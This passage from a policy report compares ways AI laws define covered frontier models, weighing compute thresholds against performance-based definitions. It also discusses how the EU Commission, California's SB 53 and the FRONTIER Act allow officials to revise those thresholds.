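It has two serious drawbacks. A developer could not be sure whether the rule covered it, because that would depend on its rivals' secret training runs. A model could also fall outside the rule without becoming any safer. With the largest runs growing fivefold a year, a run the size of Grok 4's would fall outside the factor of ten after about 17 months, around the end of 2026. A new model of that size, trained with better methods, would probably be more capable than Grok 4.

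Brundage and colleagues instead define the frontier by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition would include a capable model that was cheap to train and exclude an expensive one that performed poorly. However, it would stop covering a dangerous model once the best systems were more than a year ahead, and someone has to test a model to know whether it is covered.

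The remaining option is to let an agency revise the threshold. Officials can weigh both kinds of ageing and look at what recent models can do, but they may be slow to act. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

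The same note recommended setting aside work on the other criteria for systemic risk. The California experts had advised the opposite, that officials should be able to replace the measure as well as change the threshold. California did not give its officials that power. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the final bill removed the Attorney General's rulemaking authority and left the Department of Technology to send recommendations to the legislature. The FRONTIER Act would let officials act faster, but only to raise its thresholds. Eventually moving to capability thresholds, as Anthropic suggests, would therefore require a new law in either place.
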